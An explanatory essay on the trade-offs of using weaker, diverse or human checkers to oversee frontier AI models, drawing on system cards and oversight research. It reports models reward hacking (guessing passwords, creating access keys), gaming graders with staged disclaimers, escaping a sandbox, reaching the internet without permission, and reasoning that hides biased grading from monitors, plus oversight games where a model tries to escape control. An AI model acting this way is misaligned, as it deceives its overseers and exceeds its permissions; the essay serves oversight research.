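# What AI Developers Give Up by Using Diverse, Weaker or Slower Checkers

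## What is a diverse, weaker or slower checker, and why would a developer use one?

In AI development, a checker is whatever judges an AI model's work or behaviour, whether that is another model, a person, or a program that verifies proofs. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which build frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), need a great deal of checking. A modern model learns many of its skills by attempting tasks and receiving a score, so someone or something has to check that the tasks are sound and the scores are right. The company also has to check that the finished model behaves well enough to release. Companies increasingly use their own AI models for all of this checking.

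A diverse checker differs from the checked model in developer, training data, design or kind, and the developer picks it hoping that it will err on different cases. A weaker checker is less capable than the checked model at the task in question. A slower checker is usually a person. A human reviewer reading a frontier model's code is often all three. Each kind has drawbacks compared with using the best model available. The main reason to use one despite them is that a checker that resembles the checked model may make the same mistakes, which would then go unnoticed.

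### Where the checks occur

Claude Mythos 5.1 is a convenient model to follow through development, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long report of test results that accompanied it, identifies the checker at most stages. (The general public gets the same model, with more safeguards, under the name Claude Fable 5.1.)

Developers start checking before the model trains on a task. In reinforcement learning, they collect training environments, which are tasks with an automatic score. The model attempts these tasks repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. If a flaw in a task lets the model score well without doing the task as intended, training strengthens this behaviour, known as reward hacking. Some of Mythos 5.1's environments opened on a login screen but supplied no password, so training favoured guessing common credentials such as "admin123" or, in more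 extreme cases, creating new access keys to get round the login.

Anthropic had tested new environments for such flaws, but with older, less capable models that could not find certain hacks. It also had not gone back to check its older environments after improving the process. People reading training records by hand noticed the login problem fairly early in the run. Anthropic then audited every environment of this type, in which the model operates a computer through its screen, and found that about half either rewarded hacking or left an opening for it.

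During training, an ordinary program may score each attempt, for instance by running tests on the model's code, or another model may read the attempt and grade it. Graders can be fooled. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an earlier model, Mythos Preview, that began addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and that added many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove the habit.

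Mythos 5.1's training had a second layer of checking. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier and less capable model, read samples of training episodes from every step of the run and looked for cheating that the score had rewarded. Anthropic reports that on a large group of coding environments, it found rewarded cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for previous Claude models. Attempts at cheating were far more common, at roughly 20% to 28% of episodes depending on the model. The low figure is good news only to the extent that Opus 4.8 recognises cheating, because hacks too clever for it to catch would also lower the count.

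Developers also need to monitor new models that work as agents, using tools and taking many steps on their own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a staged monitoring system. Detectors that need little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the fragments of text that a model produces one at a time). They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use increasing amounts of computing power, and the system pages human staff for the most serious alerts. OpenAI expects those staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. OpenAI had a recent reason not to rely on pre-deployment testing alone. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures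 that the company's pre-deployment evaluations missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a long-running model.

Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic audited it in about 4,100 sessions in which an investigator model drew it into simulated situations and a judge model scored its behaviour on several dozen dimensions. Claude Mythos 5, its direct predecessor, was one of the investigators and also the judge. Mythos 5 also reviewed the draft of Anthropic's chapter on the new model's alignment and found it accurate, with some reservations about omissions. The review ends by noting that Mythos 5 is "a different model" from the one under evaluation, but the two belong to one model family, meaning models from one developer that share a design and much of their training.

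### Why the in-house model is the default, and why that is a worry

The case for using one's own best model is strong. A capable checker can follow capable work, and the hackable environments above show what happens when it can't. An in-house model also raises no question of showing secrets to outsiders. And it is fast. When Anthropic went looking in 2026 for cases in which its models had reached the internet without permission, it ended up searching roughly 481 million transcripts. At one minute each, a human team would need about 8 million hours, or some 4,000 working years. (In practice "best" often means "recent and good enough": Opus 4.8 did much of the routine screening, and it was not Anthropic's strongest model.)

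The worry is correlated errors, which two judges make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Suppose, for illustration, that two judges each miss 10% of flawed environments. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% of these environments. If the misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p), with p = 0.1. This is 5.5% at ρ = 0.5 and 10% at ρ = 1, where the second judge catches nothing that the first missed. Real pairs of models presumably fall between independence and perfect correlation.

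A false agreement occurs when two judges accept the same false claim. The developer can't see this in the logs, because the record looks exactly like one of sound work. A disagreement would have raised a flag and prompted someone to look.

Anthropic does test for a related problem, favouritism. It had Mythos 5.1 grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, labelled in one condition as written by Claude and in the other as written by another frontier model. Mythos 5.1 was only 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient towards Claude, which is reassuring about favouritism. But we learn almost nothing about shared blind spots from this test, because it compares scores for the same transcript under two labels, and a fault that Mythos 5.1 overlooks under both labels doesn't affect the difference.

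Outsiders' findings are better evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, rather than its internal evaluations, caught several recent incidents. In one, a partner noticed that Fable 5.1 had exploited a weakness in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) to read files outside it, then searched back and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same. The partner was also running different tests in a different environment, so this doesn't cleanly show that a different judge catches more. In another case, Anthropic relied on AI agents for its first search for unauthorised internet access, and the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company came across them while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator.

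Another reason to use diverse checkers is that a developer may apply them repeatedly. *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 proposal from Anthropic, describes surrounding training with many "largely-independent lines of defense". The developer would audit a model at several points, rewind training when something looks wrong, and try again. Each round selects slightly for models that pass the audits, whether or not they are safe. The proposal suggests that a developer with half a dozen or more excellent and varied checks might plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without making the checks unreliable. With only two or three checks, a handful of rounds could make them unreliable.

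### Three substitutes and what each mainly costs

One option is to have an older or smaller model, or a rival company's, do the judging. Anthropic and OpenAI tried using a rival in 2025, when each evaluated the other's models in a pilot exercise listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. A rival's model need not be weak, but using it on unreleased work means showing that work to a competitor. The main drawback of a weaker model is that its wrong verdicts can make the model being trained less capable. A developer using a monitor's verdicts in training can subtract reward for each flagged attempt (a penalty) or leave the attempt out of training (screening). In *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of remedies for reward hacking, penalties suppressed hacking better than screening did, but they also did more damage to the model's coding performance when the monitor was less accurate. One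 possible reason is that a false alarm, a flag on acceptable work, teaches the model to avoid something it should have done. Models in the experiments also learned to exploit flaws in the monitors, so a developer can lose capability without eliminating the hacking.

The main drawback of human review is that it is slow. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated review flagged environments, but a person had to rule on them, and faults began to appear faster than the company could fix them. In April, partly for this reason, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of them for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Human reviewers also dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. In a 2025 essay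 on automating alignment research (research on making AI systems behave as intended), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries about the same bottleneck on a larger scale, with AI speeding up work on capabilities while safety work waits for "slow, scarce humans".

A formal proof is an argument in a language so exact that a program can verify every step. The verifying program can be small and simple, and unlike an older model or a human reviewer, it works just as well on a proof from a system far more capable than any person. The main drawback is the development effort needed up front, because somebody has to state in formal terms what the work should achieve. For much of what developers want to check, such as whether an agent behaved recklessly, nobody knows how to write that statement. Carlsmith counts mathematics and logic among the fields with strong, established methods of evaluation, and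 contrasts them with conceptual research, where people have to rely mostly on thinking about the question.

### The alignment tax

Such drawbacks are examples of what researchers call the alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that comes from making an AI system safe. The entry on LessWrong, an online forum, describes two extremes. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version. At the maximum tax, making the system safe removes all of its performance, so the only choice is between an unsafe system and no system.

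The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two responses, which the EA Forum traces to a 2020 talk, *Current work in AI alignment*. One is to get people to pay the tax, by persuading individual companies and governments or by helping them to coordinate. The other is to reduce it, so that less persuasion is necessary. Anthropic's month-long freeze was a payment. Its later discovery about vetting looks more like a reduction: weaker models find more of the hacks in an environment if they get substantially more computing time and better prompts. (That swaps one cost for another, but computing may be the easier one to bear.)

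In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI when ChatGPT was new, split the tax into three. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. If the aligned model needs T% more computation at the time of use to match the baseline's performance, Leike counts the tax as T%. A model that always has to produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. (Leike's other example, four attempts on 10% of tasks, is given as 40% in the post, but by the same definition it should be 30%, since only three of the four attempts are extra.) A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work itself, such as researchers' time and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a raw model and having one fit to release. This delay was about nine months for GPT-3, and Leike's team later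 cut it to three.

These fit the substitutes fairly well. Weaker models mainly threaten performance, human reviewers mainly add delay, and formal proof mainly adds development work.

Leike argues that the tax that matters most depends on what the AI is used for. In a competitive market, it is the performance tax. Customers can easily switch between online models, so even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with tighter restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though Leike grants that the products also differed in other ways.

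An AI system that does alignment research isn't competing for customers, so Leike concludes that a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable, provided that it doesn't compound from one generation of models to the next. If the alignment work for a new model would take computing worth 1% of the model's development cost, a 1,000% tax would bring the total to only 11%. Development effort and delay matter more, because alignment research that falls behind capabilities would force a slowdown or a pause, which is very hard to coordinate.

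Leike's market argument implies that customers notice a checker only if its wrong verdicts have made the model worse or if it runs alongside the product. They don't see what the developer spends on vetting environments. OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead is therefore a development cost while it applies to internal training. If it applied to every customer's query, it would work like a performance tax, and it would be twice the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive.

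Whether a checker works is therefore a separate question from whether it is practical to use, particularly when rivals are releasing models in the meantime. Anthropic ran into both problems when vetting its training environments. Using older models was practical, but they let hackable environments through. People spotted the login screens that the older models had missed but could not keep up with the supply of new environments.

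## Can a weaker model judge a stronger one?

The main reason to hope that a weaker model can judge a stronger one is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Working out which two numbers multiply to give 8,051 takes trial and error, but confirming that 83 × 97 is right takes one multiplication. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives another example from convex optimisation, a branch of mathematics that finds the best value of certain well-behaved functions. A solution can come with a short certificate that lets anyone confirm that no better one exists.

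In these tasks the answer comes with something a checker can test with little work, such as a product or a certificate. Programs with a good set of tests are similar, and formal proofs, covered in a later section, are the extreme case. The checker's advantage shrinks when it can confirm an answer only by redoing the work, as with a medical diagnosis. The advantage may even reverse, as it seems to have in Anthropic's hackable training environments, where a checker had to rule out every shortcut but the model in training needed to find only one.

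### Better models make errors that are harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, taken from 12 benchmarks (standard test sets). The models were GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and 14 open models of various sizes. Each model answered each problem 64 times. Each model also checked a sample of every model's answers without seeing the answer key. The researchers measured how often each checker accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones. A good checker has to do both, since one that accepted everything would accept every correct answer but also every wrong one.

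Most checkers recognised correct answers well, but their success at catching wrong ones depended heavily on which model had written them. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly weak model. It rejected only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, which is better at mathematics than Qwen2.5-72B.

The comparison used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong answer, so harder problems don't explain the drop. The two Qwen models come from the same developer, so shared blind spots might explain some of it (the next section covers whether a checker from another family does better). But nearly all the checkers showed the same decline in all three subjects.

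Reading the wrong answers suggests why. In one problem, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the chance that the sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. A checker doesn't need to be good at probability to notice the contradiction. Stronger models more often overlook something early, such as one of the cases, and then reason consistently from there, so the solution reads well.

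Hard problems also produce false alarms. Checkers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a checker that gets the wrong answer rejects correct work. When GPT-4o graded a correct answer of 1/3 to a puzzle about swapping coloured balls, it worked out 1/5 and marked the 1/3 as an error. In 39.1% of the false alarms on hard problems, the checker had made a mistake in its own solution. On hard verbal reasoning questions, some of which had only three options, checkers did worse than a coin toss. A checker that has settled on a wrong option rejects every correct answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches its own.

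On problems of medium difficulty, a checker's accuracy at grading rose in a nearly straight line with its own success at solving problems. (Accuracy here averages the two rates, so guessing scores 50%.) On hard problems, which the average model solved 10% to 30% of the time, accuracy levelled off at around 65% in mathematics and barely changed in the other subjects. On the easiest problems, checkers that could solve practically everything still differed by about 10 percentage points in grading accuracy, presumably because finding a subtle slip in another model's solution takes more than being able to produce a correct one.

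Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B filter answers, and measured how much more accurate the remaining answers were. On very easy problems, on very hard ones, and when a strong model wrote the answers, the small checker was about as useful as the large one, but neither raised accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points. A developer could save money by using the small checker in these cases, but only because the large one helped so little.

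Filtering helped fairly weak models most. On moderately easy mathematics problems, it cut the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5.

All these models are far behind today's, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction. The decline in error detection also appeared when the researchers added a model with 235 billion parameters, and when they let checkers reason at length before deciding. (Checkers that reasoned at length did get better at rejecting wrong answers as the problems got easier.)

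### When the checked model is playing to win

The wrong answers in that study were honest mistakes. A monitor may also face a model that is working against it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treat this as a game between a checker and an opponent that is usually more capable, and estimate how often the checker wins. (Scalable oversight is the field's name for methods that let weaker judges supervise stronger systems.)

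They used four games. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy by discussion and voting. In Debate, a judge decides which of two arguing models is right. In Backdoor Code, one model plants a hidden flaw in a program and another audits it. In Wargames, a role-play, one model tries to escape a fictional company's control, another tries to stop it, and a narrator model decides what happens.

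Engels and colleagues had many models play each other, then gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as checker and one as opponent. Elo is the rating system from chess. If the checker's rating is G and the opponent's is H, then

P(checker wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. A checker 200 points behind wins 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or about 24%, of games. A checker 400 points behind wins 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%.

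G and H measure skill at one game. To relate them to general ability, Engels and colleagues use each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. They propose that a graph of game rating against general ability has three straight segments. The rating is flat at first, while models are too weak to really play the game, and then rises steadily with general ability. It levels off once a model plays as well as the game allows, as in noughts and crosses, where perfect players always draw. Results from a simple counting game roughly fit this shape, with some deviations among the less capable models.

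The slope of the rising piece has a large effect on how often a weaker checker wins. If checkers and opponents follow the same line, and each point of general Elo adds half a point of game Elo, a checker 400 general points behind is only 200 game points behind. It then wins 24% of the time, instead of the 9% it would win if it were 400 game points behind. In the real games the two roles follow different lines, so the same general gap can produce very different game gaps.

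A developer can also cover a large capability gap in several smaller steps. In chained oversight, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

In an invented game, general points convert to game points one for one, and the checker has a 400-point head start when both sides are equally able. The target model is 600 general points above the first checker. In a single step, the checker is 600 − 400 = 200 game points behind and wins 24% of the time. If the gap is split into three steps of 200 general points, the checker at each step is 200 game points ahead and wins 76% of the time. The probability of winning all three is 0.76³, or about 44%. A fourth step would lower this slightly, to 43%, because each extra step is another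 chance to fail.

Extra links help only if there is a head start. If the opponent has the advantage when the two sides are equally able, each extra link makes losing more likely, so a single step is best.

The estimates below are for a target 400 general Elo points above the first checker, with the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
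|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both sides improve, checkers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Checkers improve, opponents stay roughly level | 9.4% |

(The 9.4% for Wargames has nothing to do with the 9% in the earlier example, which was for a gap of 400 game points.)

These are poor odds, and they fall further as the gap widens. But 400 general points is a large gap, at which voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven on the usual Elo scale. A developer that checks a new model with its immediate predecessor probably faces a smaller gap.

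The estimates also rest on fitted lines that Engels and colleagues assume never level off. In the Backdoor Code games that the models actually played, even the strongest opponents won no more than about half the time against the weakest checkers, so the 10.0% estimate seems to depend on extending the lines past the models tested. Stronger opponents did better mainly because more of their planted flaws worked. A working flaw from a strong model was no more likely to get past the checker than one from a weak model.

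The opponents were also ordinary models following a prompt, and a model trained for the role might do better. Comparing the games seems more useful to me than any single rate. A developer choosing how to check should look for a format that favours the checker when the two are equally able, and in which extra ability helps the checker more than the opponent.

### Debate as an aid to the judge

Debate is far ahead in the table partly because the judge picks one of two sides and can win half the time by guessing, whereas random players almost never win the other games.

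The method is older than these estimates. Two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. A judge who couldn't have spotted a false claim alone may recognise a good rebuttal from an opponent as capable as the model that made the claim. Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* and Kenton and colleagues' *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, both from 2024, helped to establish the approach. Engels and colleagues summarise the two studies as finding that interacting with a stronger model can make a judge more accurate.

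Engels and colleagues based their debates on Kenton and colleagues' design. The debaters argued assigned sides for three rounds, and the judge decided from the transcript without seeing the source text available to the debaters. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters did not fool judges more often. This is an encouraging sign that a judge might cope with very persuasive models. Two other question sets gave similar results. On the last, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, greater ability made little difference for judges or debaters.

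But if judges improve with general ability, a developer who picks a weaker model gets a worse judge. Debate may stop the debaters' strength from counting against the judge, but it doesn't make up for the judge's own limitations. It also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, when advanced models might cooperate to mislead the judge. Some positions may also be easier to argue, whether or not they are true.

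### Reading the checked model's reasoning

A developer can also help a weak checker by showing it the checked model's reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they respond. A model planning to cheat on a coding test may write down its plan, and understanding that plan takes far less skill than finding the cheat in the finished code.

Early results were good. Baker and colleagues showed in 2025 that monitors reading the chain of thought caught frontier models' reward hacks on coding tasks with high reliability, according to Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues' *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

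The paper behind that announcement, *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes some ways to improve monitoring by using more computing power. Longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so a developer can replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The developer gets similar performance and better monitoring, but uses more computing power. Giving a weak monitor more time to think also helps it monitor a strong agent.

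A weaker model's ability to judge a stronger one depends on the evidence being in the text it reads. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) argues that developers who want better monitoring must get more information about the model's decisions into its reasoning, not just improve the monitor.

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) show how that information can go missing. They trained pairs of models from the same starting point, one with a sound reward and one with a flawed reward. In coding, they gave the flawed reward only for programs that passed some tests and failed others. In a writing task, they gave it for exceeding the stated word limit. In a grading task, the model compared two answers that people liked equally, and they gave the flawed reward for preferring the one from Google's Gemini to the one from Anthropic's Claude.

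After training, the models with flawed rewards hacked on 87% of attempts on average, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor that saw the task and the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the writing task, models reasoned about staying within the length limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long.

The monitor never saw the answers, and a simple word count would have exposed the long ones. So the 18% measures how much the reasoning revealed, and a full monitoring system could do better. The grading task worries me more, because a developer might use such a model as a checker. On that task, the monitor scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on a combined measure where 1 is perfect, so the biased grader's reasoning revealed almost nothing about its favouritism.

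Yan and Hewitt also propose a remedy that requires no prior knowledge of the flaw. They gave a language model examples of the trained model's attempts and their rewards, and had it guess what was actually being rewarded. They then added this guess to the training prompts, which taught the trained model to mention the real target in its reasoning. Monitoring scores rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

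The reasoning might still be revealing when the model can't do the task without it. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that earlier failures came from tasks where the model already had its answer and wrote the reasoning to justify it. Bürger and colleagues tested this on hard diagnosis problems that the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without reasoning. They removed one fact about the patient at a time and measured how often the model still got the answer right.

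If a model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex in the prompt and 40% without it, at least (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5, or 20%, of its correct answers depend on that information. In the experiment, this minimum was 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a clinical attribute. Both influences were almost always missing from the written reasoning.

This is strong evidence that necessary reasoning can leave out something important. It is weaker evidence about dangerous behaviour, because a patient's sex is a harmless influence that the model can take into account without reasoning about it at length. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when a behaviour requires enough consecutive steps devoted to it, as an elaborate plan might.

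Frontier models are becoming harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) list five conditions for this method to work. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, the reasoning must be readable, and it must reflect the model's actual computation. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the reasoning must provide information that the model's actions don't. Most of these conditions depend on the model being checked, so a developer can't meet them by choosing a better checker.

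Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Astra can also do many more tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind says that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than past models, but that its reasoning remains legible.

Any reduction in how much Astra writes is unlikely to fully explain why it is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports lower monitorability than Sol's at most output lengths. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. Overall, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.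 A developer can still use written reasoning to help a weak checker, but it would be unwise to assume that the next model's reasoning will be as informative.

### How much human labelling a weak judge can save

Developers also use checkers to measure how good or how safe a new model is overall, and a weak judge can mislead them. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, the new model loses a mark whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. This happens more often as the new model gets better.

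In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that, on yes-or-no questions, a judge ranks new models in exactly the reverse of their true order if every model gets right everything the judge does, and more. Real cases are less extreme. As a judge, Llama-3-70B, which has 79% accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU, scrambled the ranking of the ten best models but did not fully reverse it.

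The usual way to correct a judge's average score is to have people label a small sample, measure the judge's average error on it, and subtract that error from the judge's average score on a much larger set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also concludes that developers need human labels to correct a judge's errors, and warns that comparisons between two models are especially unreliable because the judge may err differently on each.

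Dorner and colleagues asked how many human labels a model judge can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With n human labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the best unbiased estimate is as precise as one from n/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone. They proved that ρ² cannot exceed 1/2 if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it checks, so under those conditions the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels.

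Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time. The judge is most useful if it catches every error, in which case it rejects 20% of answers, half of them wrongly. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth (ρ²) is then 0.44, so the developer needs about 560 human labels to match the precision of 1,000 labels without the judge. A judge that approved everything would also agree with the truth 90% of the time, but it would save no labels.

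Actual savings are often smaller. In tests on MMLU and a benchmark of chatbot conversations, the savings stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings, but not beyond a factor of two for frontier models.

The theorem concerns averages, so it doesn't limit how useful a weak judge can be at finding individual faults for a person to examine. It does bear on claims such as Anthropic's estimate that about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's coding episodes contained rewarded cheating. The theorem covers safety scores too. If 99.94% of episodes really are clean, a judge can pass the factor of two only by misclassifying fewer than 0.06% of them, and I doubt that many judges of any strength are so accurate. (The theorem assumes that people label a random sample. With something this rare,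 they would do better to label the flagged episodes and a sample of the rest.)

### When a weaker checker is enough

Dorner and colleagues' bound loosens when the judge is more accurate at judging than the checked model is at the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum gain is a factor of four, and if it makes a tenth as many, the maximum is twenty. A checker that is much worse at the task can still meet this condition if, for example, it can run tests or has a reference answer that the checked model never saw.

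Special training is another route. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that models trained specifically to judge can outperform larger frontier models that have only a prompt to go on, and are less prone to common biases. (Training a strong model on a weak judge's verdicts is a different matter, and its costs come later.)

Without such an advantage, a weaker checker needs to be fairly close in ability to the model it checks, and to work on problems it has a reasonable chance of solving itself. More computing time can make up for some of the gap in ability, as Anthropic found when vetting its training environments. The developer must also be able to tolerate missed faults. A checker that catches half the faults is useful for choosing what a person reads next, but is a poor final check before release.

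A developer can test much of this in advance. Zhou and colleagues suggest giving a small and a large checker the same balanced set of right and wrong answers, and choosing the small one if it does nearly as well. The wrong answers should come from the model that the checker will be used on. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's, so a developer that had tested it only on Llama's errors would have greatly overestimated how many of Qwen3-32B's it would catch.

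Such a test is easy to build in mathematics, where the developer has an answer key. For training environments or an agent's conduct, the developer can include only faults that somebody has already found, so a good result is only weak evidence that the checker would catch faults that every checker so far has missed.

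## Does a different model catch more errors if it is also less accurate?

A different model can catch more errors despite being less accurate, but only if the accuracy gap is small. Suppose a developer's best model has checked a batch of work and the developer wants a second opinion. Another model from the same family would be about as accurate but would repeat many of the first checker's mistakes. A model from another company might make more mistakes overall, but in somewhat different cases. The better choice is the one that leaves fewer errors missed by both checkers, which depends on how often each checker is wrong and how much their mistakes overlap.

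### What two checkers miss together

The earlier formula for what two judges both miss assumed that they err equally often. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the general version for false agreement:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

FA is the share of false claims that both checkers accept, p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each accepts, and ρ is again the correlation between their errors. p₁p₂ is the share that both would miss if their errors were independent, and the rest of FA is the extra share they both miss because their errors are correlated.

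Suppose two siblings each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both then accept 0.01 + 0.36 × 0.09, or about 4.2%, of false claims. Swapping one sibling for an equally accurate model with a correlation of 0.26 lowers this to about 3.3%. Out of 1,000 false claims, 33 would get past both checkers instead of 42. The new checker loses this advantage once it accepts about 15% of false claims. (The correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found within and across model families, using one kind of probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The error rates are invented.)

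In this example, the stranger can miss about 50% more faults than the sibling it replaces before the two checkers together catch fewer. If its errors were completely independent of the first checker's, it could miss up to 42% of faults. Whether a weaker stranger is worth using therefore depends heavily on how independent real models' errors are.

The formula covers only missed faults, so the comparison is fair only between checkers that raise about as many false alarms.

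### Better models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had results for 71 models on about 14,000 questions, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks from the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, models picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

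Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies. On Helm, a shared developer added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than 5. On Hugging Face, where the researchers also knew the models' designs, a shared developer or design added about 7 or 8 points, more than accuracy did.

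Choosing a checker from a different developer also doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend among 130 models. Their measure of similarity, CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

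CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of answers. If they actually agree on 91%, they score 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. (The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.)

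Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

The researchers also had nine models judge written answers from 39 models, without giving the judges an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% against Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. The link between similarity and score weakened after the researchers allowed for the answering models' accuracy, but it remained significant for all nine judges.

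Fewer faults can get through as models improve, even if the models' errors become more correlated. If both checkers' error rates fall from 10% to 5% while the correlation rises from 0.36 to 0.6, false agreement falls from 4.2% to 3.1%. The second checker would still become less useful, because it would object to only 38% of the first one's errors, down from 58%.

### How many opinions a panel is worth

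*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether adding more judges can make up for the overlap. It used nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as the right answer.

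Kohli converted the judges' correlations into effective votes, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the formula is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)). Adding judges with the same average correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

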